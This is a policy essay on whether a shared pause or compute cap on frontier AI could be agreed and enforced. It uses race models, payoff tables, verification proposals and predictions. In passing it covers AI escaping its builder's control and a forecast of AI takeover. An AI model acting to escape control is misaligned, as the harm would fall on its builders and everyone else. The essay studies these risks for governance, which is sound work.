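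The response to the November rule suggests that the United States had more control than it had been using. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not ship existing orders, and that banks suspended loans for data centers with Chinese tenants. Drug police have never been able to interrupt a trade by frightening a few large companies. Whether the pressure lasts depends on politics. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares strict enforcement with a policy of trading the controls for Chinese concessions, and describes something between the two as more likely.

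## What the comparison predicts for a shared limit on frontier AI

Export controls are meant to slow Chinese AI developers while American ones continue. A pause or a cap would bind all the leading developers, and each would accept it because the others did. Nobody has tried such a limit on frontier AI, so any forecast has to rely on how other mutual limits have worked and on how AI differs from the goods those limits cover.

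### Proposals in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask their employers to slow down alone, because every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to. The hockey players who wanted a helmet rule but played without helmets were in the same position.

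In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed the slowdown, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

Others want a prohibition. The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The campaigner Andrea Miotti argues that governments should act without waiting for another warning (Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). The most detailed treaty proposal is a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence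 for two decades. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and forbids some kinds of AI research.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for less than a cap. On November 23 he urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

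Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call of November 9. The official text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to build mechanisms that can shut their models down, even during training, but has no rule on when they must use them. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). In early December 2026, there was a good deal of support for slowing down together but no binding limit.

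### What would decide between a leak and a collapse

In the invented contests between athletes, some athletes evaded the bans when there was one big prize, and the bans collapsed when athletes lost a lot by falling behind. Which of these happens to a limit on AI would probably depend on how much a lone violator gains, how much a party that complies loses, how many parties could violate the limit, and how soon others would notice a violation.

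Under a shared limit, a lone violator's lead could keep growing for as long as the violation stayed secret, because the others would stay at the limit until they noticed. Without a limit, rivals are free to catch up, and leads in AI don't last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A violator's lead would be worth still more if the new model could speed up AI research itself.

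The longer a rival's violation goes undetected, the more a company that complies with the limit loses. If it learns of a secret training run after a month, it can restart its own work and end up a month or two behind. If it learns after a year, it might have lost most of its customers, and a government in the same position might fear for its security. AI companies and great powers also can't easily leave the contest, which is the condition for a severe collapse.

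A shared limit on frontier AI would, for now, have the advantage of few possible violators. Perhaps a dozen companies in two countries can train a frontier model, compared with thousands of elite athletes who could dope. But each violation matters more when there are so few parties. If one of two superpowers cheats, the other has no reason left to comply, whereas most of ten thousand athletes will never compete against the one who dopes.

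So a limit on AI should be broken less often than a doping ban, but it should be more likely to collapse if a serious violation comes to light. Small violations might not end the agreement, because a party that suspects its rival of running a few forbidden experiments may prefer to complain, or quietly do the same, rather than restart the race.

### A model of the race

The best-known model of competition to build powerful AI is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams with given capabilities race to finish first, and each chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe, and if the AI isn't safe, everybody gets nothing.

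A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everybody knows everybody's capability, and that the leading team is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, the second team can win by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team stays behind only if

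*s* ≤ *d* / *e*,

so the leader takes that much care and no more. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, care is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only half as strong, care doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

The danger also depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. If two teams have total enmity, and their capabilities are unknown even to themselves and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each team chooses a care level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the capabilities then become public, the average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Armstrong and his colleagues call it surprising that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. It grows because teams in a close race know that a small cut in care will decide it. Leaders who know they are far ahead take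 more care, but not enough to offset the added danger in close races. More teams and more enmity can also increase the danger.

Under an agreement to limit AI, rivals need to know whether the others are complying, because a government that can't rule out a rival's secret program may start its own. The model leaves this out, since its teams can only race more or less carefully and can't agree to stop. It therefore doesn't show that a limit works best when rivals know nothing about each other. It does suggest that inspectors should tell each side whether the other is keeping to the limit without revealing how close the other is to a breakthrough. The International Atomic Energy Agency handles some intelligence this way.

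### When the winner might lose too

People lose more from a limit on frontier AI than from a doping ban, because frontier AI is useful in itself. But they lose only part of that usefulness under a cap on new models, since everyone can keep using existing models.

A bigger difference from doping is that the builder of an AI system might be among the victims even if it finishes first. A doping cyclist risks his own health in return for a real chance of winning. If an AI system escapes its builder's control, the harm falls on the builder, the rival and everybody else.

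In an invented example, two rivals each decide whether to hold back or race. Being level with the other is worth 50 and being ahead is worth 100. Whoever develops the AI also gains 20 from using it. If either races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both at −100.

| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | Race while the other holds back | Hold back while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
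| 5% | 50 | 109 | −5 | 61.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 76 | −20 | 36 |
| 40% | 50 | 32 | −40 | 2 |

At 5%, both sides do better if both race than if both hold back, so neither wants a limit. At 20%, both would like a limit but each would break it, as in the prisoner's dilemma of doping. Enforcing the limit requires an expected sanction of more than 26, such as a penalty of 60 with a 50% chance of detection. At 40%, neither side wants to race as long as the other holds back, so the limit needs no penalty.

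Both sides want a limit when the risk is above about 12%, and they keep it willingly when the risk is above about 32%. Without the benefit of 20, they would want a limit at any level of risk and would keep it willingly above 25%. The usefulness of AI therefore makes a limit harder to agree on and to keep.

Disagreement about the risk can prevent a limit even when one side badly wants it. Suppose one government thinks a race has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and the other thinks the chance is 40%. The optimistic government races whatever its rival does. The pessimistic one then expects a payoff of 2 from racing and −40 from holding back, so it races too. Two pessimistic governments can also fail to hold back, because each has to be more than 70% sure that the other will do so first. Inspections can give them that confidence, but they can't change an optimistic government's estimate of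 the risk.

The pessimist's choice changes if a second racer makes disaster more likely, as it probably would if competition leads both to take less care. If joining the race raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%, the pessimist expects −49 from racing and −40 from holding back alone, so holding back is better. A government that is frightened enough might hold back even without an agreement.

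People who work on AI disagree about the risk by at least this much. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. It also covers many skeptics. Amodei thinks companies and governments can make the risks very small "with the right choices", but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes him for asserting this more than arguing for it. Amodei also calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

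Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws the opposite conclusion. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it can without losing. Much of the dispute between Lifland and Amodei is therefore about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, which nobody can yet measure.

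Des Browne's argument for a prohibition that every government could accept holds for the 40% row of the table but not for the 5% row.

### Could anyone enforce it?

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* replied that the US government lacked the staff and technical means to check compliance and would have to rely on companies' own reports. It said that without a whistleblower, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect", because data and computing power are easy to get and have countless legal uses, whereas uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few uses.

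Other critics think a ban could work but that enforcing it would do terrible harm. Matthew Barnett, who has written a good deal about AI forecasting, argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. He reasoned that research would move to countries with looser rules, and that better methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Enforcers would then have to watch everyone who owned a computer.

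Supporters of a limit answer that ordinary computers are far from sufficient to train a frontier model today. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all of the best ones. A data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100s uses about 150 megawatts for the chips, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, and is hard to hide from satellites or the power company. The Brookings comparison with uranium was therefore too pessimistic about large training runs, but it is much more accurate for small experiments, which look like any other computing.

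Published proposals for verification mostly combine a few methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would have governments register AI chips and inspect the data centers that hold them. Amodei wants evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The Paris declaration promises protected channels for whistleblowers.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They would cap that first share at about 15% and let companies use the rest for other work, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay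 an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They don't think a year is enough and would use the time to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

A cap like this is easier for companies to accept than a plain ban, because they can sell the computing power they stop using for research. Companies that cheat would probably exceed the cap by a little rather than a lot. A company that secretly went back from 15% to 64% would have over four times as much computing power for research, but it would have to pass off about half of all its computing as something else. A company that went from 15% to 20% would have a third more for research, and it could probably defend the increase as a difference of opinion about what counts as safety research. Auditors might reduce the scale of cheating without ending it, as the biological passport seems to have done in cycling.

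The chips already in circulation are a harder problem. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 1% would still be 200,000, more than enough for a large secret data center. Smugglers have probably already brought that many into China. Still, somebody would have to gather the missing chips in one place and power them, or link distant sites and lose a lot of speed.

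Insiders may be the best protection against a secret training run. Such a run needs skilled staff, and more than a thousand of the people at the American companies who might work on one have publicly asked for ways to slow AI development. But a government can screen and threaten the staff of a secret program, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program.

How intrusive enforcement has to be depends mainly on how much computing power it takes to do something dangerous with AI. As long as it takes a large data center, enforcement means inspecting large data centers and chip factories, which is no more intrusive than nuclear inspection. If a few dozen chips are ever enough, Barnett's fear becomes realistic.

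### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic wants the time mainly to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that no safety incident led to the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

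Lifland reports a much smaller effect on the world. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length, which he considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Its research continues during the delay, so it will start pretraining in January with better methods than it had in November.

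Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for its own AI research, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it stays modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's model too, so they don't independently confirm Lifland's. All of them are forecasts about a process that nobody has yet observed.

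The delay counts a little against the simplest version of the dilemma, in which no competitor ever gives anything up alone. Anthropic may lose some ground to OpenAI and Google, although restraint can also benefit the company. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals then copy those practices to compete for staff. But six weeks is about what the dilemma would lead us to expect from a company that takes the risk seriously and has close rivals, because it gives the company time to fix some problems without losing its competitive position.

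In September Guterres had warned that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Anthropic's delay is isolated, and outsiders mostly cannot verify it. But the 2 to 3 days can't be used to forecast the effect of a shared limit, because a limit that also covered research, as Larsen and Dean propose, would restrict work that this delay did not.

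### How falling costs wear a cap down

In the 1990s American officials had to keep raising their limit on computer exports. If a cap on AI training is meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability, officials have to keep lowering it, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in two years, about 1,600 in four and about 200 in six, even if chips did not improve. By that point, thousands of companies and universities could break the limit with chips that fit in a small room, and the agreement would resemble a drug ban, with far more potential violators than anyone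 could watch.

A cap would also slow this progress, since researchers test new methods by training models. A limit on research would slow it more than a limit on large training runs alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes research restrictions in its draft agreement partly for this reason, and concedes that advances in AI methods could still weaken the agreement. Restrictions on research are harder to verify than restrictions on data centers, and they raise the same free speech questions that encryption controls did.

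Another worry is that chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI would leap ahead as soon as the pause ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one rough match. The land speed record barely rose from 1939 until 1963, then jumped within two years when drivers could get jet engines developed for aircraft. Governments also rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and talented people may have left the field by the time a ban ends.

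This is reassuring if governments end a pause deliberately, but less so if the pause collapses. If a treaty failed because one side had cheated, neither side would phase out the restrictions, and investment would rise sharply. Chips would probably have improved too, because companies would have kept buying them to run existing models.

### Predictions

Some of the predictions below can be tested only if a limit is adopted, which may never happen. The prediction about insiders is the least certain because it rests on a few cases, such as the Soviet weapons program and Russian doping. The prediction about chipmakers tests the main finding from the historical cases, that the number of suppliers matters more than the buyers' motive.

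| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Before the end of 2028, no leading AI company stops training new frontier models for more than six months for safety reasons while its main rivals continue and no law requires it to stop. | One of them does. |
| Washington and Beijing don't agree on a binding cap until both governments publicly treat losing control of AI as a serious danger to themselves. | They agree on one while either still dismisses the danger. |
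| If the United States caps only its own companies, most of them comply, but the government loosens the cap within a year of a foreign model clearly overtaking the best American one. | The cap survives that year unchanged. |
| Under a cap with inspections, the first proven violations are small, such as a training run slightly over the limit or research under a false label. | The first proven violation is a secret training run at least ten times over the limit. |
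| If a major power turns out to have built a clearly stronger model in secret, its main rival resumes development within a year. | The rival keeps to the cap for longer than that. |
| An employee or defector exposes the first large secret violation. | Inspectors, satellites or chip records expose it first. |
| If a treaty fixes the cap at a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far, and never lowers it, legal models match the best models from the date of signing within four years. | No legal model matches them by then. |
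| Evasion rises sharply once chipmakers outside the agreement can mass-produce competitive AI chips, even if AI is no more valuable than before. | Such chips become plentiful and evasion stays about the same. |
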